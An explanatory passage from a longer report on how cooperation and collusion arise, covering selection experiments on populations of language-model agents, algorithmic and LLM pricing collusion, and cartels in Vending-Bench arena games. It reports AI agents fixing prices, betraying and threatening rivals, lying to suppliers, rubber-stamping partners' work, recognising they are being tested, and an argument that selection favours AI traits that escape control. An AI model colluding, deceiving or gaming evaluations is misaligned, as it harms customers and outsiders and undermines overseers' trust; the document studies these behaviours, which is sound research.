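Larger communities also punished unfairness more, consistent with earlier cross-cultural work in *More 'altruistic' punishment in larger societies* (Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues, 2008). This punishment can protect outsiders when uninvolved people are willing to punish on their behalf. A trader who cheats a visitor has more to fear if his neighbours would punish him for it than if they punish only people who cheat each other.

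A functioning market differs from the die-rolling and bribery experiments in three ways. Traders often meet the same outsiders again, or meet people who have heard of their reputation, whereas the leader in the bribery game changed at random every round so that nobody could build one. Customers can refuse to buy, but the experimenters in the die-rolling game paid for every reported match. Traders may also have to answer to a court whose judges belong to neither side, while nobody could punish a leader who took bribes. No experiment described here varied these conditions separately, so their relative importance is uncertain.

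Repeated contact and the ability to retaliate do not always stop groups from harming each other. The Turkana and their neighbours have long raided each other, and the raids continue. A group whose neighbours can only retaliate has reason to become better at fighting, but it has reason to behave fairly towards customers who can take valuable business elsewhere.

Trading partners may need outside enforcement once they can no longer keep track of each other. The economic historian Avner Greif describes how Genoese merchants long relied on personal reputations. As they grew richer, checking on everyone took too much of their time, and they eventually adopted a formal legal system based on Roman law. Modern governments also ban price-fixing agreements between firms, because competition for profit rewards a successful cartel as readily as a better product. Such a ban protects customers only if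 the officials who enforce it answer to someone other than the firms, which could otherwise bribe them to ignore the cartel.

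## Populations of language models under selection

People can spread a norm by copying successful neighbours, and language models can copy each other more directly, because one agent's written strategy can become part of another's instructions. In at least three experiments, language-model agents, or the users who choose them, survive or get copied according to how much they earn. All three select individuals rather than teams, so they are better tests of whether cooperation lasts than of whether it turns into collusion.

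### Advice from the top half

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) has 12 agents play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In every round the agents pair up, and one agent in each pair, the donor, gives up any number of its units. The recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, so a recipient cannot repay its donor. After 12 rounds, each agent still has 10 units if nobody gives anything, and the average is 30,720 if everyone always gives everything.

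Agents can still reward generosity, because a donor sees how much the recipient gave in the previous round, how much that recipient's partner had given in the round before, and so on, going back up to three rounds. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity, in which an agent helps because a later donor may help it.

After each game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, and each modified those strategies to write its own. Each run lasted ten generations, and all its agents used the same model. Vallinder and Hughes did five runs with each of three models, all now old.

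| Model | Average resources over ten generations | Share of encounters with punishment, when allowed | Effect of allowing punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose strongly in three of five runs | 0.06% | Higher resources |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Rose in several runs, then crashed | 14.29% | Much lower resources |
| GPT-4o | Fell slightly in all five runs | 1.65% | Little change |

The first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its units in the three successful Claude runs, and 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that societies that start below some threshold of generosity end in mutual defection, though five runs are little evidence for where that threshold lies. The strategies also grew more elaborate. One first-generation Claude agent opened by donating 40%, while one from the tenth generation opened with 62% and had a separate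 rule for recipients who had given less than 24%. In a similar comparison, GPT-4o's opening donation fell from 20% to 6%.

The punishment results come from a second version of the game, in which a donor could spend some of its units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents used this option so often that they impoverished each other. Claude agents did better when they had the option, but they used it in only 0.06% of encounters, or roughly four times in the approximately 7,200 encounters across five runs. The threat of punishment may have been enough, since agents rarely have to enforce a norm that almost nobody breaks. Or the improvement may be luck, given how much the runs varied.

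Selection may not explain the growth in Claude's generosity either. It could if generous agents ended up richer and survived, but Claude may also tend to write strategies that are more generous than the advice it reads. Newcomers make up half of the population, so if each gave 9% more than the survivors, average donations would rise by 4.5% per generation even if the survivors were chosen at random. In the best Claude run, donations rose by 4.35% per generation.

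In the Price equation, this copying bias is part of the extra term for differences between parents and their copies. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they cannot rule it out. They noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors, while new GPT-4o agents were often less so. They also found some evidence of selection. In six generations of the best Claude run and two of the best GPT-4o run, the survivors had given more than the agents that dropped out. A neutral control, with survivors drawn at random, would have shown how much of the change came from rewriting alone.

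A third possible cause is the instructions, which told every agent that the best-performing half would survive. An agent could therefore work out a strategy for surviving without inheriting one.

### Users who copy better-paid peers

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied much larger populations by having the models write their strategies in advance. Each model first described a strategy in words and then turned it into computer code. Half of the prompts asked for a "Collective" strategy, using words such as altruistic or prosocial, and half asked for a "Selfish" one. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies between them, for three games of 20 rounds:

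- In the public goods game, a player keeps 1 unit or contributes it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 units if at least half of the players contribute, and nobody does otherwise.
- In the common pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows. If all of them harvest at the higher of two rates, they destroy a full stock in one round.

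The population consisted of 512 simulated users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, users played four games in randomly formed groups. Each then looked at one random peer and copied that peer's model and attitude with a probability of

**1/(1 + e^(−β × (peer's payoff − own payoff)))**

Users were more likely to copy peers who earned more, which is called payoff-biased imitation. Payoffs ran from 0 to 1, and the strength of selection, β, was 1, so the bias was mild. A user with a payoff of 0.4 copied a peer with 0.6 about 55% of the time, and the largest possible gap raised the chance only to 73%. After copying, the user drew a new strategy from those that the same model had written with the same attitude. Each trait also had a 0.25% chance of changing at random.

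Willis and colleagues ran each setting 100 times for 2,000 generations. The table shows the averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare is the players' total payoff, scaled so that 0% is the worst possible total and 100% is the best.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
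| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, Selfish users took over in all three games and welfare collapsed. Willis and colleagues think group-level selection probably protected cooperation in two of the games when groups were small. If half of all users are Collective, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of containing only Collective users, and such a group can earn far more than others. A random group of 64 will almost never contain only one type of user.

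Group-level selection alone would not be enough, though. When groups of n people form at random, about 1/n of the variation is between groups. Under the condition from cultural group selection theory, the benefit-to-cost ratio B/C must then exceed 3 in groups of four and 63 in groups of 64. In the public goods game, the ratio is only 1 for players who always contribute or never do. Many Collective strategies contribute only while enough others do, which probably helped. These strategies gain for 20 rounds if enough others contribute and lose little if they don't.

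Without selection, Collective users would average 50%, because random changes favour neither attitude. Selection therefore reduced their share in five of the six settings. Small groups mostly slowed the decline. The exception is the common pool game in groups of four, where 84% of users ended up with Gemini. Nearly half of those had the Selfish version, but in small groups it still harvested with enough restraint to keep welfare high, so the label in a prompt is a poor guide to how much harm a strategy does.

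Stronger selection generally reduced the Collective share further, and larger groups were still riskier. But group size affects more than the level at which selection acts. In the public goods game, a contributor recovers half a unit in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so contributors also lose more in the larger group.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, kept groups at six players and varied the population size. Players had to fill a shared pool over ten rounds or risk losing their savings. Two players in the same game face the same risk, so whoever contributes less always earns more. When the whole population was one group of six, selection on payoffs favoured the model that contributed least, and groups succeeded less often. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share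 when the risk was moderate or high. In a larger population, a player in a successful group can outearn a free-rider in a failed one. However, population size also affected how quickly one model could replace another, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that advantage.

In all these games, only players can lose. Willis and colleagues mention a real case in which outsiders were harmed. AI companies' crawlers, competing to download training data, overloaded some small code-hosting sites and took them offline. The site owners' losses did not count against the crawlers.

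### Two markets for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included the neutral control that the donor game lacked. It also kept the rules from the agents so that they couldn't plan a way to survive.

Each population had 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before any question. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, it paid 1 unit for each token (a fragment of text) it wrote, and there was no fine for errors.

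An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. Its replacement received a rewritten copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The rewriting model had no information about the market and was told only to vary the text. The neutral control had no money. Each round, two random agents left, and new agents with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts replaced them.

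| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The payments explain the direction of the change. With fines, an agent that is right 37% of the time loses 215 units per round on average, while one that is right 94% of the time gains 70. With token charges, an agent that writes 309 tokens loses 209 units per round and goes bankrupt in the fifth. Only agents that write fewer than 100 tokens make a profit.

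Accuracy collapsed in the second market because the model needs to write out its working to multiply large numbers. Accuracy and token use were correlated at 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, and almost as strongly in the neutral control. Selection for short answers therefore also lowered accuracy. Some surviving prompts described the agent as "a silent calculator" or included the phrase "silence is mandatory". In eight of ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder.

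Selection for short answers also favoured wrong ones here, much as selection for correct answers also favoured deference in Soubki and colleagues' experiment. Selection for short answers could favour collusion too. An agent that approves a colleague's work without reading it writes fewer tokens than one that checks, so a penalty on token use might favour false approvals even though nobody meant to reward them.

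In the neutral control, accuracy rose from 38% to 67% without any selection, apparently because rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.117), but anyone comparing only the first and last rounds could easily have attributed it to selection. Fines raised accuracy by 57 percentage points between those rounds, but by 27 relative to the control. Token charges lowered it by 27 points between those rounds and by 57 relative to the control. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection. The exception is the rise in token use under fines, which did not differ significantly from the control.

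The agents in the second market are not colluding, because they never interact and each gives its customers wrong answers on its own. The customers still resemble outsiders, since they bear a loss that does not affect any agent's balance.

### The experiment that is missing

An experiment to test whether selection on teams produces collusion would have to reward teams for something that can harm an outsider, and record the harm without counting it in the score. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have done this with language models and a neutral control.

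The false-paperwork example from the beginning suggests a design. Pairs of agents process forms for a programmed customer, and each agent can mark its partner's form complete without doing the work. The hours gained and lost are the same as in that example. After every round, the experimenter removes some pairs and replaces them with rewritten copies of others, keeping both members of a pair together. Different populations follow different rules for choosing which pairs to copy:

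| How the experimenter chooses pairs to copy | Score of a pair that trades false paperwork | Score of a pair that does no favours | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours the pair saves | 4 | 0 | False paperwork spreads |
| Hours the pair saves, minus the customer's loss | −2 | 0 | False paperwork declines |
| At random | Does not matter | Does not matter | Only chance and copying bias |

If false paperwork spread faster under the first rule than under random copying, selection would be the likely cause. If it declined under the second, the omission of the customer's loss would explain the difference. A fourth population, in which the experimenter scores each agent separately and reshuffles the pairs, would show whether scoring teams makes collusion more likely than scoring individuals.

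For the result to be interpretable, neither the agents nor the model that rewrites their prompts should know how the experimenter chooses whom to copy, as was the case in Pilgrim and colleagues' markets. Agents should be removed equally often in every population, because each rewrite is another chance for copying bias to affect the prompts. The agents should also have a way to help each other honestly, so that the experimenter can distinguish an increase in false paperwork from a general increase in helpfulness. Since agents in one population share ancestors, each population counts as a single observation, and ten populations per rule may be too few.

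At the end of the experiment, the experimenter could put evolved agents with unfamiliar partners, in a setting where false paperwork no longer benefits them. Agents that continue have probably inherited the behaviour, while those that stop may have been working out each time that it would benefit them.

Several studies have parts of this design. Huynh and colleagues cite one in which prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection. It is the closest precedent for the selection part, but their description mentions no outsider. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) put agents into two competing teams of three and told them to pursue a high team score. Two of three models cooperated most when they also met their own teammates repeatedly. The experiment had no step that copied the winning team,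 so it shows how models respond to a stated goal rather than to selection.

Other studies report harm closer to the kind collusion causes. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that competing agents became deceptive as they revised their own strategies. Pilgrim and colleagues describe its setting as a contest for contracts, in which agents won more work by misrepresenting their abilities. The researchers did not select among teams, however. In Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein's *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents that did each other unreviewed favours often harmed an absent team. The researchers recorded that team's losses but left them out of the agents' rewards, and this study also involved no selection.

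Agents do such favours even without selection, which is a good reason to insist on the neutral control. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) gives another reason. In a task where agents lost nothing by favouring their own group, a group label alone produced 6 to 9 points of favouritism, and ten rounds of shared history added almost nothing. A team experiment would therefore start with some favouritism, and only an increase beyond the control would count as evidence of selection.

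### Will AI systems evolve at all?

In all three experiments, the researchers decided what counted as success. People disagree about whether AI systems outside the laboratory will be under Darwinian selection, and whether that would make them dangerous.

Hendrycks argues that selection is a concern because AI systems can easily meet Lewontin's three conditions for it. He argues that competition between developers already erodes safety, and that selfish systems will become more common if they spread better, even when nobody intends this and no system has a selfish motive. Developers can't solve the problem just by choosing better objectives, because no objective selects against every form of deception.

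The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels developed the argument in a 2026 paper. Its abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They claim that a breeder scenario can turn into an ecosystem scenario. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Farmers avoided this problem because breeding cows to give more milk didn't make them better at escaping. AI developers, however, select for intelligence, which may help a system deceive them or escape. Manipulation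 doesn't require great intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates its hosts without any.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but think that the more that intelligent people direct the process, the less it resembles the blind competition that made animals selfish. They consider domestication a better comparison, since dog breeders decided which dogs had puppies and bred out aggression towards people. Even a highly competitive market may favour docile AI if customers want it.

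In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry also objects to how easily people attribute motives to AI. A moth's deceptive wing pattern serves its genes, because the genes spread when the pattern fools a bird. He argues that a deployed language model does not benefit from deception in this way, because its future copies do not depend on whether it deceives anyone. He sees its apparent deception as an imitation of deceptive people, which can still be worrying but does not serve a drive to survive.

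Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, respond that developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, and may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and that regulators should plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry answers that dog breeders succeeded without knowing anything about genetics. He also thinks such precaution ignores the benefits people lose when they restrict a technology, as with nuclear power.

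The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues concede that the self-copying seen so far did not result from evolution. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how close the danger is, and neither side offers a way to measure that. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the breeder and ecosystem scenarios are useful but hard to regulate without measurable thresholds.

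Boudry seems right that AI development today is much closer to breeding than to life in the wild, but domestication protects only those the breeder cares about. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* mentions that people bred pit bulls and rottweilers to be aggressive towards other animals, but not towards their owners. Pilgrim and colleagues controlled every step of reproduction in their token market, and its agents still evolved to give customers wrong answers.

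His point about deception is also stronger for a finished model than for one in training. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that fools the grader, so deceiving people affects how the next version behaves. A ban on self-replicating agents would prevent the ecosystem scenario, but it would not change what developers reward when they choose which agents to keep.

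## Pricing agents that keep prices high

In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated arithmetic markets, the agents never interacted with each other. Most real sellers watch their rivals' prices and respond to them, and companies increasingly use software to do this. Sellers that respond to each other's prices can collude against buyers even though nobody scores them as a team and each pursues only its own profit.

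### Two sellers and a hundred buyers

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 10 per unit. In every round, 100 buyers want one unit each and will pay up to 16. They buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Economists call this Bertrand competition. If the sellers compete for only one round, the price falls to about 10, because whoever charges more loses every customer.

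If both charge 16, each sells 50 units and earns 300. A seller that drops to 15.99 sells all 100 units and earns 599. Suppose that the other seller responds by charging 10 from then on, so that neither earns anything again. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of profit that arrives a round later. Keeping to the high price is then worth

**300 + 300δ + 300δ² + … = 300/(1 − δ)**

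while undercutting is worth at most 600. The high price holds if δ is at least one half.

Collusion becomes harder with more sellers, because each gets a smaller share of the market but can still take all of it by undercutting the others. With n sellers, collusion is sustainable only if the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/n.

| Sellers | Profit per round for each at a price of 16 | Most that one can earn by undercutting | Lowest δ at which 16 holds |
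|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 600 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 200 | 600 | 2/3 |
| 8 | 75 | 600 | 7/8 |

The punishment doesn't have to last forever. If δ is 0.9, two rounds at a price of 10 cost the undercutter 270 + 243 = 513 in today's terms, more than the 300 it gained. One round would cost only 270, so undercutting would still pay.

Undercutting doubles a seller's profit at any shared price above 10, so the same calculation shows that a price of 12 can last, just as 16 can. The theory shows that collusion can last, but it doesn't predict whether sellers will begin to collude or which price they will choose.

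Whether selection favours the high price depends on which sellers the selector compares. Someone who looks at a single round in one market sees the undercutter earn 599 and its rival nothing, and will copy the undercutter. A software company that compares its pricing programs across many markets and rounds sees them earn 300 each per round where both sellers keep the price high, and nothing where they are in a price war. It will keep the programs that sustain high prices, even though it scores each program only on its own profit.

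### Programs that learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would learn to keep prices high. The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program estimates, as Goodman's tournament learners do, what each move will eventually earn in each situation. A move was a price, and a situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 situations, so each program's table of estimates had 3,375 entries.

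After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

**new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation)**

The learning rate, α, determines how much one period's experience changes the estimate. A program often tries random prices at first and later almost always charges the price with the highest estimate.

The two products differed slightly, so a small price cut attracted some of the rival's customers but not all of them. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged about 1.92. Each firm earns about 51% more at the monopoly price than at the competitive price. A firm that undercuts the monopoly price by the most profitable amount earns 22% more than the monopoly profit for one period.

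The programs had no instruction to cooperate and could communicate only through their prices. They typically earned roughly 70 to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have brought them. Calvano and colleagues then forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in response, and the two gradually returned to the high price over the next several periods. The first program lost more profit from its price cut than it gained.

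The programs learned this behaviour in training. They could not reason about a rival's plans, and their tables contained no punishment strategy at the start. Each program learned to keep its price high because the other was learning to punish price cuts.

Q-learning programs would be awkward to use in a real business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, note that these programs need long and costly training and that competitors can easily exploit them. Other researchers had found that outcomes changed substantially after a small change to the programs' information, which was to include the fact that customers buy less at higher prices.

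### High prices without any threat

Under a rival explanation, learning programs can reach high prices without punishing anybody. In 2022, the economists Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza described "spontaneous coupling," in which two programs' estimates become statistically linked because both learn from the same events.

The earlier market can illustrate the idea if the sellers may charge only 16 or 14. One seller's profit is then:

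| Own price | Rival charges 16 | Rival charges 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 300 | 0 |
| 14 | 400 | 200 |

In any single round, a price of 14 earns more than a price of 16, whatever the rival charges. But a simple program may record only its own average profit at each price, not the rival's price. If the two sellers choose independently and each price is equally likely, the average profit is 150 at a price of 16 and 300 at a price of 14, so both programs correctly settle on 14.

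Now suppose the sellers charge the same price in 90% of rounds. The average for 16 is 0.9 × 300 = 270, and the average for 14 is 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 400 = 220, so both programs rate 16 higher. In this example, they make the mistake whenever their prices match more than 80% of the time.

The match can arise by itself. While both sellers charge 14, both lower their estimates for that price, so they tend to try 16 at about the same time. If one goes back to 14, the other starts losing money at 16 and soon follows, so their prices match again. Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai also found in 2021 that programs could reach high prices while ignoring their rivals' prices, because their price experiments became correlated.

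Buyers pay 16 under both accounts, but the accounts imply different remedies. Removing a program's memory of the last round's prices stops it from punishing a price cut, but it can still become coupled to its rival. In Banchio and Mantegazza's model, coupling disappears if a program also works out what its other prices would have earned against the rival's actual price, because 14 earns more in both columns of the table. The forced price cut is good evidence that Calvano and colleagues' programs, which had a memory, punish price cuts, but it doesn't show that every learning program with high prices does.

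### Language models that avoid price wars

Fish and colleagues replaced the Q-learning programs with a language model and kept the market almost unchanged. They collected their main results in December 2023 and January 2024 with GPT-4, which is now an old model. Two agents competed for 300 periods. In each period, each agent saw both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profit, and notes it had written for itself earlier. The instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention collusion or that the competitor was a computer.

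Both agents received one of two versions of the instructions. The first told them to explore different strategies without undermining profitability. The second suggested risky or aggressive options and mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. In 21 runs of each version, average prices ended above the competitive level. The first version led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits close to a monopoly's. When the researchers asked GPT-4, it answered that lower prices sell more, so the difference did not come from new information.

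Fish and colleagues suspected that the agents kept prices high to avoid starting a price war. Of 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. These sentences are a tiny share of the text, and what a model writes may not drive its decisions. To test the effect directly, the researchers reset a run to an earlier point, replaced the agent's notes with another run's notes, which advised against a price war, and let it continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

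On average, the agents also responded to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices, and these cuts faded over several periods. This pattern is much like the one Calvano and colleagues found, but it arose differently. The language models' weights did not change during the experiment, and nobody selected the more profitable agents. The agents worked out their strategies within a run. Their earlier training must have left them inclined to avoid price wars, but Fish and colleagues say nobody yet knows which part of that training was responsible.

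The high prices persisted when the researchers added noise, made demand for the two products unequal or gave the firms different pricing software. A later check with the newer GPT-5.2 gave similar results, so the high prices were not specific to one early model.

### With and without a private channel

More recent agents collude faster when they can talk. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment from August that placed between three and eight agents in a Bertrand game. Each agent aimed to maximise its own profit, and all paid the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, one of them wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

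Three rounds are far too few for the agents to discover collusion by trial and error. They most likely recognised the situation from their training data and proposed the standard solution. Having up to eight sellers should have made an agreement more fragile, as the table of discount factors shows, but they still made one.

Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication, but the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic classes this matching as collusion, but it is weaker evidence of collusion than an agreed price floor, because competition also pushes sellers with equal costs to the same price. The test for collusion is how far the common price stays above cost, since sellers that all charge a penny over the wholesale price harm nobody.

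Similarity between the agents probably helped. Anthropic points out that copies of one model tend to act alike in the same situation, so each can guess what the others will do. But similarity can also destroy cooperation. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, the agents all chose the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which ruined their scores.

Like sellers with posted prices, sellers in auctions can collude through messages. The forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* reports simulated auctions with three buyers and three sellers over eight rounds. All the models tested used the message channel to form cartels, negotiating price floors and enforcing them. Eight rounds leave little time to punish a seller who breaks the agreement. If the sellers know which round is the last, nobody can punish a price cut in that round, and a purely selfish seller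 should expect the agreement to unravel. Agents that colluded anyway either did not reason that far ahead or gave some weight to keeping a promise.

### Cartels among vending machines

The longest record of AI cartels comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year. The model starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, negotiate and set prices. Its score is its final bank balance. Vending-Bench Arena puts several models' machines at the same location and lets the models email each other.

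In an early case, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, had formed a cartel to fix prices in the arena. But such agreements did not always hold. In a July 2026 game, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed a minimum selling price of $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026).

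Customers in the arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so Sol gave up one cent of its 65-cent margin to take nearly all the sales. Opus sold no water the next day. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, a Ukrainian report on the game, writes that Opus accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report Sol to the simulated management, reasoning that Sol had been competitive rather than fraudulent. Сизов adds that when Opus matched the new price, Sol complained to management and demanded that Opus be fined or disqualified.

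Customers gained from Sol's betrayal, but only by a cent. The arena agents deceived each other because each played for its own score, whereas deception among Southampton's team-mates would have hurt their team. Distrust among colluders can protect outsiders, but not reliably. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in other games Claude Opus 4.8 joined an agreement, raised its main drink prices by about 34% and later noted that the collusion had held perfectly. It often threatened a price war against agents that strayed from the agreed price. It told one of them that it had deeper reserves and that the other agent would run out of money first.

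The models differ widely in how readily they collude:

| Model | What Andon Labs observed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Formed cartels in 4 of 12 internal business simulations, and accepted invitations in the arena |
| Claude Fable 5 | Formed cartels in 9 of 12 internal simulations, and was the only model to propose one in five arena games |
| GPT-5.5 | Never accepted an invitation in the same five arena games |
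| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time |
| GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 | Did not collude in four arena games |

These samples are small. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally prone to form cartels, a difference as large as 9 against 4 would arise by chance about one time in ten. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, so it had more chances to propose coordination. But the proportion of its emails about coordination was also more than twice as high.

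Identifying price-fixing as wrong did not stop agents from doing it. In one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude, but apparently to avoid a penalty in the simulation. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused on ethical grounds.

### Did training cause the cartels?

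All these agreements arose within a single game, and no model's weights changed during play. But some model versions colluded more readily than others, so training may have shaped this tendency.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that its predecessor, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 did not show the same misconduct in Vending-Bench, but it made less money, fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals.

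This is valuable evidence because the developer knows what it removed. It supports the idea that training a model to succeed in business can also make it deceive people, much as training for correct arithmetic made Soubki and colleagues' model more deferential. It is weaker evidence about cartels, because the passage in the system card is about dishonesty rather than price-fixing, and because a model in Vending-Bench 2 runs its machine without competing models to collude with.

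Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices and divided up markets, though less often than earlier models. Other misconduct, such as lying about refunds, was gone. Removing the training may have reduced collusion, but the training can't have been the only cause of it.

Even the reduction has other possible explanations. Opus 4.8 was worse at bargaining in general, so it may have been less able to negotiate a cartel. Successive versions of a commercial model also differ in much more than one part of their training. A proper test would take two copies of the same model, give the business training to only one, and put both in the arena against the same opponents.

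Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of these three later models colluded, but all of them deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories to obtain discounts, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it had not paid for. GPT-6 Sol did well commercially without colluding, earning an average of $10,530 in the arena and winning three of the four games. However, its opponents were not running a cartel, so this does not show how a seller that does not collude would do against one.

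### How far do these markets resemble real ones?

Language models often realise that they are in a simulation, which makes their conduct there hard to interpret. Opus 4.8 was frequently aware of it, and Andon Labs thinks this could have made collusion easier to justify, since no real customer would pay more. At other times, this awareness led the model to consider what penalty the designers might have programmed, so it can bias the results either towards collusion or away from it.

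The problem has grown with newer models. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench and recalled details from the paper that introduced it, including how the simulation calculates demand. The model treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It placed smaller orders than it should have and finished twelfth. Test results from a model that behaves like this are weak evidence of how it would run a real shop.

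The markets also meet most of the conditions for easy collusion that Idowu and colleagues list, including the absence of newcomers. In the example with 100 buyers, a newcomer that charges 15 would take every customer and earn 500 in its first round. The two established sellers would then have to compete with it or let it into the agreement, which would lower each seller's earnings to 200. Real sellers also compete on quality and delivery, and their costs differ, so they may not agree on a price.

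The agents also faced no punishment from outside. In the July arena game, every complaint to the management address got a reply saying that management might or might not act, and it never did. In most countries, a company that fixes prices risks large fines, and its managers may go to prison. An agent that ignores the law in a game where nobody enforces it might be more careful when its owner could face such penalties, although Fable 5's remarks give little reason to expect this.

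Some evidence comes from real markets. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Where two stations competed, their margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. This is what we would expect if the programs were colluding. It is hard to explain by better demand prediction, since a station could benefit from that even if its competitor did not use the software. But the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in how they set prices, and they could not see what the programs were doing.

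Companies have also begun to use language models for pricing. Fish and colleagues mention airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu as adopters of generative AI for this purpose. They also cite a 2026 study which found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. This correlation doesn't establish that the software raised prices, because more profitable firms may have adopted it sooner. Language models have sustained high prices in laboratory experiments without being instructed to, but how often they do so in real markets is unknown.

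### Written rules and enforced rules

If agents collude because it pays, an overseer can tell them not to or make it stop paying. A study from January 2026, *Institutional AI* by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, compared the two approaches. Its agents were sellers that chose how much to sell, after which the market set the price. They could collude by holding back goods. The researchers tested six combinations of models under three conditions, with 90 runs in each:

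| Condition | What the agents faced | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | Only the profits and losses of the market | Severe collusion in 50% of runs |
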